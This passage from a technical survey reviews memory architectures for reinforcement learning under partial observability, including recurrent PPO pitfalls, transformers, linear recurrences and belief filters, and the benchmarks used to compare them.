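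With one architecture and one set of training settings, R2D2 quadrupled the previous best score across 57 Atari games and exceeded human level on 52 of them. Atari games need little memory, so these results are better evidence of how well the training worked than of how far back the agent could remember.

### What recurrent PPO has to get right

PPO throws its data away after each round, so staleness is a smaller worry. It has other traps, and Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization*, wrote them down because earlier papers had mostly left them to the programmer. In their main set-up, 32 copies of the environment run for 512 steps each, which gives 16,384 steps per round. The steps then go through four stages:

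1. Cut the data at every episode boundary, so that no memory leaks from one episode into the next. Long episodes can be cut again into segments of fixed length.
2. Give each segment its starting vector, which is zeros at the start of an episode and otherwise the vector with which the previous segment ended.
3. Pad short segments with zeros, so that all have the same length and the computer can process them together.
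4. Mask the padding when computing the loss.

The masked loss is

$$L^{\text{mask}} = \frac{\sum_t \text{mask}_t\, L_t}{\sum_t \text{mask}_t},$$

where the mask is 1 for real steps and 0 for padding. If one episode lasts 100 steps and another 20, padding makes 200 positions, of which 80 are empty. Without the mask, 40% of the loss would come from steps that never happened.

The layers that encode images work fastest on all 16,384 steps at once, while the recurrent layer needs the same data grouped into sequences, so the program has to rearrange it twice. PyTorch, the software library Pleines and colleagues used, treats the first dimension of the data as time by default, and a careless rearrangement scrambles the sequences without any error message. They also once passed an empty hidden state by mistake, which PyTorch replaced with zeros without warning, and their gradients exploded.

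Small tests don't reliably catch these mistakes. One test used CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, with the velocities hidden to make memory necessary. An agent trained without masking still did fairly well.

Stored hidden vectors become slightly stale in PPO, because it makes several passes over each batch and the vectors are out of date after the first update. Pleines and colleagues tried recomputing the vectors and the advantages between passes. They judged the slight gain not worth the extra computation, although Ndousse had reported in 2020 that refreshing the vectors helped. Using the fresher data for more passes made performance much worse.

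### Mortar Mayhem and Searing Spotlights

The same study introduced two games that require the agent to keep updating its memory, unlike the T-maze, where it only has to remember one cue. In Mortar Mayhem, the agent watches a sequence of ten movement commands and then carries them out in order on a grid, with five steps for each. Each correct move gives a reward of 0.1 and the first mistake ends the episode, so the maximum return is 1. The agent must remember the commands and which ones it has already carried out. Agents without recurrence failed even when all ten commands stayed on the screen.

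A random seed determines each level. An agent trained on 1,000 seeds did well on new levels. Training on 500 seeds gave a return below 0.6 on new levels, and training on 200 gave far worse results. With five possible commands, there can be up to $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, sequences. An agent that has seen at most 1,000 of them and can follow new ones has learned something close to the rule "store the list, then follow it". The test set was small, with ten new seeds for each of five trained agents.

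In a second task, the ballet, which Lampinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, the agent watches two, four or eight dances and must then identify the one it is asked for. It mastered its 500 training seeds but sometimes did worse than chance on new ones, and training on 1,000 seeds did not help. It did generalise when every episode had the same number of dances with the same delay between them.

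In Searing Spotlights, the agent searches a dark arena for coins while avoiding moving spotlights. It sees itself and the coins only in the first few steps or when a spotlight falls on them, so it has to work out its position from its past actions. Recurrent PPO failed completely on this task, but it learned to collect a coin when the spotlights stood still and the agent and the coin were three times their normal size. Enlarging them did not help while the spotlights moved. Pleines and colleagues concluded that the spotlights distracted the recurrent network and suggested trying a transformer.

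They later found that this explanation was wrong. Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Gym*, went back to a version of the game in which everything is always visible, and changed one setting at a time:

| Agent, with everything visible | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRU, old settings | 43% |
| GRU, with a loss for reconstructing the image | 39% |
| No memory, old settings | 96% |
| GRU, advantages not normalised | 100% |

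Most PPO programs normalise the advantages, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In this game the raw advantages were around 0.0002, and normalising stretched them beyond 5. Normalisation made the average gradient 19 times as large. Rewards are rare, so much of what the division magnified was probably noise. Without normalisation, and with some other changes to the settings and the game, GRU agents also learned to play in the dark.

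The first study attributed the effects of a fault in the learning algorithm to the agent's memory. This was an easy mistake to make because the fault harmed the recurrent agent far more than the memoryless agent, which reached 96%.

### How well a tuned recurrent agent can do

Researchers had made similar misjudgements on a larger scale. Papers on partially observable problems often used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with a recurrent network as a baseline, found that it did badly, and proposed something more specialised. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022) challenged this practice in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*. The baselines they examined almost all differed in design, with training sequences ranging from 1 to 2,048 steps.

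One study compared its own recurrent agent with six specialised methods, each on the tasks that method's inventors had chosen. Most of the 21 environments involve simulated robots.

| What is hidden | Specialised method | Environments | Result for the recurrent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| positions or velocities | VRM, which learns a model of the environment | 8 | better on 6 |
| the task, fixed for each episode | off-policy variBAD, which infers the task explicitly | 3 | better on Semi-Circle and Wind |
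| the task, fixed for each episode | on-policy variBAD | 3 | much better on one, worse on two |
| friction and density, judged on the worst cases | MRPO, which optimises the worst case | 3 | better on average and in the worst cases |
| physical properties, some outside the training range | EPOpt, which trains for robustness | 2 | on Hopper, equal inside the range and better outside it |
| what earned a delayed reward | IMPALA+SR, which reassigns rewards to earlier steps | 2 | solved both with a hundredth of the experience |

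By their count, the recurrent agent was at least comparable on 18 of the 21 tasks. It lost to on-policy variBAD on Ant-Dir and Humanoid-Dir, where off-policy algorithms like theirs do worse than on-policy ones even when nothing is hidden.

The comparison somewhat favours the recurrent agent, because Ni and colleagues tried many designs and reported the one that worked best on each benchmark. They also trained agents that could see the hidden state, which should have set an upper limit on performance, but these often did worse than the recurrent agent. They attribute this to having tuned the settings for the recurrent agent only. If so, tuning could improve performance more than seeing the hidden state does. The recurrent agent also trained 17.5 times more slowly than MRPO for the same number of simulated steps, although it was five times faster than VRM.

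Most of the improvement came from a few choices. One was to give the actor and the critic separate recurrent networks. With a shared one, the agent learned nothing on Semi-Circle, a toy task. The critic's gradients were of a very different size from the actor's, and probably drowned them out. For other choices, they changed one thing at a time, starting from the design that did best on average:

| Change | Environment | Before | After |
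|---|---|---|---|
| add past rewards to the input | Walker-P | 982 | 1,345 |
| replace TD3 with SAC | Ant-P | 311 | 2,124 |
| replace LSTM with GRU | Walker-Robust | 766 | 931 |
| context length from 64 to 400 | Cheetah-Vel | −85.2 | −74.6 |
| context length from 64 to 5 | Walker-V | 121 | 264 |
| context length from 64 to 5 | Hopper-Generalize | 0.292 | 0.415 |

The last row gives success rates on physical properties outside the training range, and the other rows give returns. Each row shows the environment where the change mattered most, so these are the largest effects, not typical ones.

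On Walker-P the robot perceives positions and angles but not velocities. The reward depends partly on how fast it moves, so past rewards reveal something about the velocities, and adding them to the inputs raised the return by a factor of 1.3. TD3 and SAC are both off-policy actor-critic algorithms, but TD3 learns a deterministic policy, while SAC learns a randomised one and rewards it for staying random. Switching from TD3 to SAC raised the return by a factor of 6.8 on Ant-P, a four-legged robot with complicated dynamics, but TD3 did better on most of the benchmarks. The choice between LSTM and GRU usually made little difference.

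### Why a shorter memory can help

An agent can do better when it trains on sequences of 5 steps instead of 64, and one reason may be that the extra steps contain little new information in some tasks. Two successive positions are enough to estimate a velocity. On Hopper-Generalize, the hidden properties stay fixed for the whole episode, so a few steps of movement may reveal most of what the policy needs. The other 59 steps then add noise and lengthen the products of derivatives, which can vanish or explode. They may also give the network more accidental details of the training environments to fit.

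This doesn't explain the result on Walker-V, where the robot perceives only velocities. It has to add up velocities over time to work out its posture, so a longer memory ought to help. The agent with five steps of memory still did better than the one with 64, which suggests that the agent with 64 steps had the information but could not learn to use it.

In *Balancing Context Length and Mixing Times for Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Riemer, Khetarpal and colleagues (2024) add a reason unrelated to neural networks. They link a policy's context length to its mixing time, the time it takes to evaluate the policy reliably. If actions depend on the distant past, an unusual start to a run can affect behaviour for a long time, and the learner needs more experience to tell whether a policy is good or was just lucky.

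None of this helps when the right action depends on something the agent observed much earlier. Ni and colleagues trained on whole episodes for the two tasks with delayed rewards, and on Cheetah-Vel, training on sequences of 400 steps worked better than on sequences of 64.

### A lower learning rate for the memory

Training on short segments also creates a mismatch, because the deployed agent carries its hidden vector through the whole episode, which is far longer than the segments used in training. Resetting the memory during deployment removes the mismatch but limits how far back the agent can remember. Luo, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Recurrent Off-Policy RL Requires a Context-Encoder-Specific Learning Rate*, instead investigated why long sequences make training unstable.

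Suppose one gradient update changes the network's output and its next hidden vector by at most $\epsilon$ when its input and current hidden vector stay the same. In a sequence, the hidden vector does not stay the same, because the network feeds its own changed vector back in. If a difference in the hidden vector shrinks by a factor $K_h < 1$ at each step, the gap between the old and new vectors after $t$ steps is at most $\epsilon(1 + K_h + \dots + K_h^{t-1})$. With $K_y$ for the effect of the hidden vector on the output, the outputs $y_t$ and $y'_t$ before and after the update satisfy

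$$\|y_t - y'_t\| \le K_y\, \frac{1 - K_h^t}{1 - K_h}\,\epsilon + \epsilon$$

With $K_y = 1$ and $K_h = 0.99$, the bound is about $6\epsilon$ after 5 steps, $48\epsilon$ after 64 and $101\epsilon$ in the long run. So a $K_h$ close to 1, which lets a network remember for a long time, also magnifies every update. This is worse in off-policy learning, because the critic's training targets come from the network's own estimates, which then fluctuate.

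The remedy is to use a lower learning rate for the recurrent part and the usual one for the other layers. Luo and colleagues combined this with SAC and eight critics and tested the agent on 18 partially observable tasks and five fully observable ones. Training became much more stable, and the agent did notably better than earlier recurrent agents on the partially observable tasks. Experiments without the separate learning rate confirmed that it was necessary.

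*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports the same for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. In its bandit experiments, the recurrent part used a learning rate of 0.000003, compared with 0.0001 for the layers after it. Some older comparisons used one learning rate for the whole network, so they may have underrated recurrent memory.

Training has also become faster. A recurrent off-policy agent that learns from images has to encode a whole sequence of them for each replayed sample, which makes recurrence impractical for researchers with little computing power. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) reduces this computation by feeding the recurrent network from an encoder with some fixed layers that need no training. Adding this design to leading non-recurrent agents raised their Atari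 scores, measured relative to human play, by 35.6%.

### Learning without going back

Backpropagation through time runs backwards over stored data. Real-time recurrent learning, which Williams and Zipser described in 1989, carries the gradient forwards instead. Alongside the hidden vector, the agent keeps a matrix $J_t$ that records how each hidden number depends on each parameter:

$$J_t = \frac{\partial m_t}{\partial m_{t-1}}\, J_{t-1} + \frac{\partial m_t}{\partial \theta}$$

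Multiplying $J_t$ by the derivative of the present loss with respect to $m_t$ gives the full gradient immediately. The history isn't cut into segments, so in the T-maze the gradient at the junction includes the effect of the first step, however long the corridor. The gradient can still vanish, because computing it multiplies the same derivatives together.

The obstacle is the size of $J_t$. A fully connected network with $n$ hidden numbers has about $n^2$ recurrent weights, so $J_t$ has about $n^3$ entries and each update takes about $n^4$ multiplications. For $n = 256$, that is 17 million entries and 4 billion multiplications at every step. If each hidden number depends only on its own past value and the input, most of $J_t$ is zero and an update takes roughly as many multiplications as running the network.

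*Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that $J_t$ also becomes stale, because it contains derivatives computed with parameters the agent has since changed. The method is known to converge if the learning rate is small, which is another reason to train the memory slowly.

*Real-Time Recurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Lemmel and Grosu, 2023) combined forward gradients with an actor-critic method that learns during the episode. The combined method solved a varied set of partially observable tasks. Lemmel and Grosu intended it partly as a model of learning in the brain, which has no obvious way to replay an episode backwards. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) applies forward gradients to streaming learning, where the agent learns from each step as it arrives and keeps no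 replay buffer.

### When convergence is guaranteed

Until recently, the evidence for recurrent policies was almost entirely experimental. Cayci and Eryilmaz (2025), in *Recurrent Natural Policy Gradient for POMDPs*, prove guarantees for a method whose actor and critic are both recurrent networks of a kind that takes little compute, in which each hidden unit depends only on its own past value and the input. The actor uses the natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step according to how much it changes the policy's behaviour rather than its parameters.

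The recurrent critic can estimate a policy's value as accurately as desired, given a wide enough network, enough iterations and long enough sequences. Perceptual aliasing rules out this guarantee for a memoryless critic.

The required width and number of iterations depend on the largest recurrent weight times the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for tanh. If this product is below 1, the influence of old inputs fades, and the width and number of iterations needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$, regardless of the sequence length. If it is above 1, both also grow geometrically with the sequence length. For a product of 1.1 and a sequence of 100 steps, the factor is about 14,000, as in the exploding gradient example, because 1.1 is again multiplied by itself 100 times.

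The proofs therefore cover short memory well, but they imply that this kind of network may need very large resources for long memory. To limit the product, the method pulls the weights back whenever they move too far from their starting values, as practitioners also do with these networks. The proofs also assume that the learner can restart the environment, that a very wide network of this type can represent the true values, and that the policies in training explore enough to produce every history the best policy would. In a T-maze with a long corridor, an untrained agent that moves at random seldom explores that much in a practical number of episodes.

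## Attention and linear recurrence as memory

A recurrent policy keeps a single memory vector, so it has to select what to store before it is clear what will be needed. With attention, the agent instead stores a vector for every past step and selects which of them to read at each new step. Linear recurrence keeps the single memory vector but simplifies its update, which makes training much faster and reduces accuracy less than one might expect.

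### Attention over past steps

At step $t$, an attention layer computes a query $q_t$ from the current input. Each stored step $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and learned matrices produce all three. The output is a weighted average of the values:

$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{D})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D})}$$

Here $D$ is the length of the keys. In the T-maze, the network can learn a query at the junction that matches the key of the road sign and no corridor key. The output is then almost exactly the value stored at the sign. During training, the gradient from the turn reaches the sign directly, without the long product of derivatives that makes gradients vanish in a recurrent network.

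A long history dilutes the weights. Suppose the sign's score (the exponent in the formula) is 5 higher than that of every other step. With 10 other steps, the sign gets a weight of 0.94, but with 1,500 it gets only 0.09. Training on long corridors can raise the lead to 10, which restores the weight to 0.94, but training on short corridors doesn't require so large a lead.

Attention's weighted average ignores order, so the network also needs an encoding of each step's position. A transformer stacks several layers, each made of attention followed by a small feed-forward network. Transformer-XL, a 2019 version, stores a fixed window of past steps and encodes how far back each one lies. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that this lets the same attention weights apply at every distance within the window. Agents using Transformer-XL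 normally block attention across episode boundaries.

### Why early transformers failed and what gating changed

Transformers already dominated language processing when researchers found them very hard to train with reinforcement learning. In one 2018 study, transformers failed even on simple bandit tasks, where the agent only has to find out which of a few actions gives the most reward. Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019) found in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* that a standard transformer often did no better than a random policy.

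Parisotto and colleagues traced the problem to the path from the observation to the policy. Each part of a transformer layer adds its output to its input, and the standard design then normalises the sum. In a network of 12 layers with two parts each, the encoded observation goes through 24 normalisations before it reaches the policy. They moved the normalisation to the input of each part, which leaves a path along which the observation can reach the policy unaltered. An untrained layer's own output is close to zero, so the agent starts out with a roughly memoryless policy. They hypothesise that this helps because an agent has to learn basic behaviour, such as walking, before it can make good use of memories, such as where it has walked.

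Their network, GTrXL, also replaces each addition with a gate of the kind used in a GRU:

$$(1-z) \odot x + z \odot \hat h, \qquad z = \sigma(W u + U x - b)$$

The vector $x$ enters the part, $u$ is what the part computes from it, $\hat h$ is a mixture of the two, and $\sigma$ maps numbers to the range from 0 to 1. A GRU applies its gate from one time step to the next, whereas GTrXL applies it from one layer to the next. The constant $b$ starts at 2, so $z$ starts near $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$ and the gate is mostly closed. In a memory maze test, agents that started with $b = 0$ learned much more slowly.

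The main test was DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks, with 10 billion steps of training. On its scale, a random policy scores 0 and a human scores 100.

| Memory | Score | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, three layers | 99.3 | 9.25 |
| Standard Transformer-XL | 5.0 | 28.6 |
| Transformer-XL, normalisation moved | 107.0 | 28.6 |
| GTrXL, half width | 111.5 | 22.4 |
| GTrXL | 117.6 | 66.4 |

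Moving the normalisation accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the standard transformer. The gates made training more reliable. In the memory maze, Parisotto and colleagues tried 25 random combinations of settings for each network, and the loss diverged in 16% of the runs with moved normalisation alone but in none with GRU-type gates. The comparison with the LSTM is harder to interpret, because even the half-width GTrXL has more than twice as many parameters. However, GTrXL's advantage was largest on the tasks that depend on memory, which suggests that attention helped the agent remember.

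### What each step costs

Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023), in *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, compare how computation grows with the length $L$ of the history:

| Memory | Acting, per step | Training on $L$ steps | Parallel over time in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | constant | $L$ | no |
| Transformer | $L^2$ | $L^2$ | yes |
| Linear recurrence (S5) | constant | $L$ | yes |

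The $L^2$ figure for acting assumes that the transformer recomputes its whole window at every step. If it stores the old keys and values, a step takes about $L$ operations. With a history of 1,000 steps, each layer compares one query with 1,000 keys, while a GRU updates one vector. Training on the same history takes about half a million comparisons per layer. This computation is a heavier burden in reinforcement learning than in language modelling, because the agent has to act to produce its own training data.

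One way to limit the computation is to compress old steps. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026), the agent has a working memory of fixed size. When it fills, a second transformer compresses the older steps and the existing long-term memory into a few vectors, and a gate merges these with the existing long-term memory. The newest steps stay uncompressed. This brings recurrence back, but the long-term memory updates only when the working memory fills, not at every step.

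*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that transformers have no explicit way to discard selected memories. If the T-maze has several rounds, all the old signs stay in the window, and the network has to learn to read only the latest.

### Memory length and credit assignment length

A transformer may do better than an LSTM on a long task because it recalls distant observations better or because it is better at working out which distant action earned a reward. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) separates these two abilities by defining a length for each.

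The reward memory length of a task is the smallest $n$ such that the last $n$ steps predict the next reward as well as the full history does. The transition memory length is the same for the next observation. A policy's memory length is the number of recent steps on which its actions really depend, which may be fewer than it can read. Ni and colleagues prove that, for the optimal policy with the shortest memory,

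$$\text{policy memory length} \;\le\; \text{value memory length} \;\le\; \max(\text{reward memory length},\ \text{transition memory length}),$$

where the value memory length is the number of recent steps needed to predict the return.

The argument runs backwards from the end of the episode. Let $n$ be the larger of the two lengths on the right. At the last step, the value of an action is its expected reward, which the last $n$ steps determine. One step earlier, the value is the expected reward plus the best value after the next observation. The last $n$ steps determine that reward and the odds of each next observation, and together with that observation they contain the next step's window of $n$ steps. The same holds for every earlier step, so an agent never needs more than the last $n$ steps to choose well.

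The theorem is useful because the two lengths on the right can be worked out from a task's rules without solving the task. The bound can be very loose, though. In a task called Repeat First, the agent must keep repeating the episode's first observation. The reward depends on that observation throughout, but a policy that has answered correctly so far can copy its last action, so its memory length is 2.

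The credit assignment length measures how long it takes for a good action to lead to more reward than a worse one. For a given history and policy, it is the smallest $n$ such that a best action has strictly higher expected total reward over the next $n$ steps than any action that isn't best. The length for a policy is the largest such $n$ over the histories that can occur under it, and the length for a task is the smallest length of any optimal policy. If the only reward comes at step $T$, the credit assignment length is $T$.

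Bakker's T-maze is long by both measures, because in the corridor only the final reward distinguishes walking on from walking back. Ni and colleagues therefore built two versions. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts on the cell with the sign and receives a small penalty at each step on which it is behind a steady walk to the junction. Because the penalty is immediate, the credit assignment length is 1. In the Active T-Maze, the agent starts one cell east of the sign. Its best first move is west, to read the sign, but it gets no reward for this until it turns at the junction.

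| | Passive T-Maze | Active T-Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Memory length | $T$ | $T$ |
| Credit assignment length | 1 | $T$ |
| Transformer | solves the task at every length tested, up to 1,500 | fails at 250 |
| LSTM | at 250, does worse than the best memoryless policy | fails at 250 |

Both agents used the same Q-learning algorithm, had 128 units in each hidden layer, and trained on whole episodes, with ten seeds per condition. The transformer agent reached the junction in the Active T-Maze, and it evidently had enough memory for the task, because it solved much longer Passive T-Mazes. Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment was the limiting factor. I think some of the difficulty arises because the two skills depend on each other, since looking at the sign doesn't help until the agent can use it, and the agent can't learn to use a sign it rarely looks at.

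Transformers did better than LSTMs at credit assignment lengths of around 100, and a second layer helped further. At 250, a second layer was not enough, and four layers did no better than two. The 1,500-step result also comes from a task with very simple observations. In Passive Visual Match, where the agent sees a colour in a small image and must later find the matching door, transformers beat LSTMs only slightly, and both stayed close to the one-in-three success rate of the best memoryless policy. On simulated robots with hidden positions or velocities, where a few steps of memory are enough, transformers mostly needed more experience than LSTMs.

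### Linear recurrence

The simplest recurrent network applies tanh to its memory at every step. A linear recurrence leaves that out:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$$

The nonlinear layers before and after this update process each step separately. A decaying trace is the special case in which $A$ multiplies every entry by the same forgetting factor. The state-space layers in Recall to Imagine are also linear recurrences.

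In the linear recurrent unit (LRU), $A$ is diagonal, so each entry of the memory has its own complex factor $\lambda_j$. The magnitude of $\lambda_j$ sets how fast the entry fades, and its angle sets how far the entry rotates at each step. The LRU's formula for $\lambda_j$ always gives a magnitude below 1, so the memory cannot grow without bound.

Training is fast because two steps of a linear recurrence combine into one step of the same form. Write $b_t$ for $B x_t$. Then

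$$h_2 = A(A h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = A^2 h_0 + (A b_1 + b_2)$$

A pair consisting of a matrix and a vector describes any stretch of the sequence, however long, and the rule for joining two neighbouring stretches is

$$(A_1, b_1) \bullet (A_2, b_2) = (A_2 A_1,\; A_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

This rule is associative, meaning the grouping of steps doesn't matter. A graphics processor can join steps 1 and 2 while it joins steps 3 and 4, then join the results, and so on. For 1,024 steps, this takes on the order of ten rounds instead of 1,024. With tanh in the update, two steps do not combine into one step of the same form, so the processor has to go through them in order. Acting remains sequential in either case, because the next observation doesn't exist until the agent has acted.

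The training data usually contain several episodes end to end. A GRU starts again from zeros at each boundary, but a parallel computation never passes through the boundary in order. Lu and colleagues solved this for S5, a state-space layer, by attaching a flag $d$ to each pair, which is 1 if a new episode starts there:

$$(A_1, b_1, d_1) \oplus (A_2, b_2, d_2) = \begin{cases} (A_2 A_1,\; A_2 b_1 + b_2,\; d_1) & \text{if } d_2 = 0 \\ (A_2,\; b_2,\; 1) & \text{if } d_2 = 1 \end{cases}$$

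If the right-hand stretch contains a new start, the rule discards the left-hand stretch. The rule is still associative, so the computation stays parallel. On POPGym, a set of small memory tasks, Lu and colleagues found that S5 outperformed a GRU and ran more than six times as fast. In *Reinforcement Learning with Fast and Forgetful Memory*, Morad, Liwicki and colleagues (2023) report that their memory model, a set of decaying traces, trained about a hundred times as fast as recurrent networks and achieved higher rewards without any change to the other settings.

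Morad, Lu and colleagues (2024) show in *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* that a memory update can be fast without being linear, as long as it is associative and has a neutral starting element. The running maximum, for example, is not linear, but grouping its inputs differently doesn't change the result. They call such an update a memoroid when it is combined with one function that encodes observations and another that reads out the memory. S5, the LRU, fast and forgetful memory and a linear form of the transformer all fit the definition, and a general version of the reset flag works for all of them.

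This removes the main reason for cutting episodes into segments. Morad and colleagues found that the gradient computed on segments is often a poor approximation of the true one. They instead lay whole episodes end to end on a single "tape", with reset flags at the joins. The tape needs no padding or masks, and it raised returns and reduced the amount of experience agents needed.

### Why a linear memory can track a belief

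The belief update multiplies, sums and rescales, so it isn't linear, but it becomes linear in the logarithm of the belief when the hidden state moves in a fully predictable way.

Suppose each state $s$ has exactly one successor $\sigma(s)$ and no two states share a successor, so that the transition is a permutation. The prediction step of the belief update normally sums over all the states that could lead to $\sigma(s)$, but here there is only one, namely $s$. The belief after observation $o_t$ is therefore

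$$b_t(\sigma(s)) \propto O(o_t \mid \sigma(s))\; b_{t-1}(s)$$

Let $w$ be the logarithm of the belief. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$w_t(\sigma(s)) = w_{t-1}(s) + \log O(o_t \mid \sigma(s)), \qquad \text{or} \qquad w_t = P w_{t-1} + \ell(o_t)$$

The matrix $P$ moves each entry to its new place, and $\ell(o_t)$ lists the log-likelihood of the observation in every state. Rescaling would subtract the same number from every entry, so the filter can skip it and recover the exact belief with a softmax at the end. The update is a linear recurrence with $A = P$.

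In the tiger problem, the tiger stays where it is while the agent listens, so $P$ changes nothing. Each report of "left" raises the left entry relative to the right one by $\log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$. A lead of two "left" reports gives a difference of 3.47, which the softmax turns into a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. If the state moves, as when a robot goes round a ring, the evidence for each position moves with it.

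With random transitions, several states can lead to the same one, and the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of logarithms. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) show that the idea covers every deterministic transition, including those in which states merge. The filter then also needs the time step and the last few observations. If the agent's actions change the state, the matrix has to depend on the action, which still allows parallel training. In that case they assume that every action permutes the states. A wall breaks this assumption, because stepping west from either the first or the second cell of a corridor leads to the first.

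Their main result concerns transitions that are nearly deterministic, with a deviation of size $\varepsilon$. The adaptive logit filter fades old evidence slightly:

$$w_t = (1-\delta) P w_{t-1} + \delta\, \ell(o_t)$$

Without fading, the filter reacts slowly to an unexpected jump, as a plain count does. With too much fading, it follows the noise in the latest observation. Zhao and colleagues prove that with $\delta$ proportional to $1/\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the long-run probability of picking the wrong state is of order $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$, the same order as for the exact Bayesian filter. The proof requires every observation to have nonzero probability in every recurring state, and different states to have different observation distributions, either immediately or over a cycle.

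The guarantee holds for small $\varepsilon$ and includes an unspecified constant. When moves fail one time in ten, $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$ is already 0.23. At the other extreme, where the state is completely random at each step, memory does not help identify it, so a linear filter loses nothing. The theory gives little guidance on environments between these extremes.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the filter in RingWorld, where an agent on a ring of 12 positions must reach goal cells and avoid traps. Its moves sometimes overshoot or slip, and it observes only which of four beacons seems strongest. PPO learned quickly from the adaptive filter's output, but slowly and erratically from the exact log-belief, whose entries drift ever further below zero. It did best when a softmax turned those entries back into probabilities. An S5 layer trained from scratch needed 256 numbers to match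 a trainable version of the filter that used 12. It still did worse than the filter built from knowledge of the environment, so training doesn't reliably find a good representation even when one exists.

### What transformers may be unable to track

*Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) argues that attention is poorly suited to tracking a changing state. Its standard example is parity, in which the agent sees one binary digit per step and must say at the end whether the number of ones was even. A recurrent network needs to store only one bit, which it flips whenever it sees a one.

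Changing a single digit in a string of length $n$ always changes its parity, but it changes the output of a given softmax transformer by an amount that shrinks like $1/n$. The sign's weight in a long corridor shrinks for the same reason. If the layers that turn the transformer's output into an action have a bounded slope, as neural networks that output values or probabilities do, they cannot tell odd from even in long enough strings. Lu and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument. An agent that takes the action with the highest value can act on an arbitrarily small difference, and other researchers have constructed a transformer that recognises parity in this way. The theorem also concerns strings of unlimited length, whereas Ni and colleagues' transformers could reach 1,500 steps because they trained at that length.

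A further theorem covers fixed lengths. A transformer uses the same number of parallel rounds for any input length, while a recurrent network performs one update per step. If the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as conjectured, there are state-tracking problems that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can solve once the input is long enough. Lu and colleagues know of no benchmark with discrete states that is this hard.

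Linear recurrence isn't guaranteed to handle parity either. If its matrix can depend on the input, it can easily track parity by multiplying the memory by −1 for each one and by 1 for each zero. With a fixed matrix, the natural solution is to count the ones and let later layers determine whether the count is odd or even. In experiments with strings of 25 digits, both an LSTM and an LRU tracked parity, while the transformer's internal vectors reflected little besides the current digit.

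The broader test used eight simulated robot tasks with hidden positions or velocities. The average scores were 88.2 for the LRU, 74.6 for the LSTM and 39.3 for the transformer. The LRU beat the transformer on all eight tasks, and the LSTM beat it on five. When nothing was hidden, the three scored about the same, so the transformer's weakness is related to partial observability.

It probably has little to do with circuits. By Ni and colleagues' estimate, the tasks with hidden velocities require a memory of just two steps, which attention can easily handle. Slow learning is a likelier explanation, given that GTrXL had 10 billion steps to overtake the LSTM. The stronger practical argument against transformers is that other architectures now have long memory too. In the same study, the LRU matched the transformer on the Passive T-Maze and beat it on Passive Visual Match.

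### Unitary and untrained memories

If a memory is to last, its matrix should neither shrink nor stretch it. A unitary matrix, the complex counterpart of a rotation, preserves the length of every vector. The permutations in the log-belief filter are unitary too. Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, replaced the GRU in recurrent PPO with networks of the form

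$$h_{t+1} = \sigma(U h_t + V x_t),$$

where $U$ is unitary, $h$ is complex, and $\sigma$ here changes the size of each entry but not its angle. This function makes the recurrence nonlinear, so these networks give up the parallel training of S5 and the LRU.

They tested three variants on seven tasks with five seeds each. In RockSample, where a rover uses a noisy sensor to find out which rocks are worth collecting, the best variant got about twice the GRU's return on the smaller of two grids. The largest gain was in a version of the survival game Craftax that hides the agent's inventory, where some variants got close to five times the GRU's return. On a T-maze with a corridor of 75 cells and on a simulated running robot, the unitary networks and the GRU got about the same return. The variant whose matrix depends on the observation did best on a walking robot but failed to learn Craftax.

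The Craftax figure should be treated with caution, because Bhethanabhotla and colleagues could not reproduce the GRU baseline's published score on that task. On most other tasks, they tuned their own networks and kept the published, already tuned settings for the GRU. They also found that the complex parameters needed a much smaller learning rate than the rest of the network, as Luo and colleagues had found for ordinary recurrent layers.

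Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, took the opposite approach and did not train the memory at all. They initialised a GRU or an LRU at random, froze it, and trained only the layers around it. In a recall task where the agent sees one bit and must report it after a delay, these were the longest delays with a perfect score:

| Memory | Trained | Frozen |
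|---|---|---|
| GRU | 128 | 128 |
| LRU | 512 | 256 |

Over 18 POPGym settings, the frozen LRU had an average return of 0.464, against 0.458 for the trained LRU, and it had about 40% as many trainable parameters. On robot control it kept 95% of the trained LRU's return, and on four games played from images it scored 0.694 against the trained LRU's 0.624. The frozen GRU kept between 89% and 95% of the trained GRU's return.

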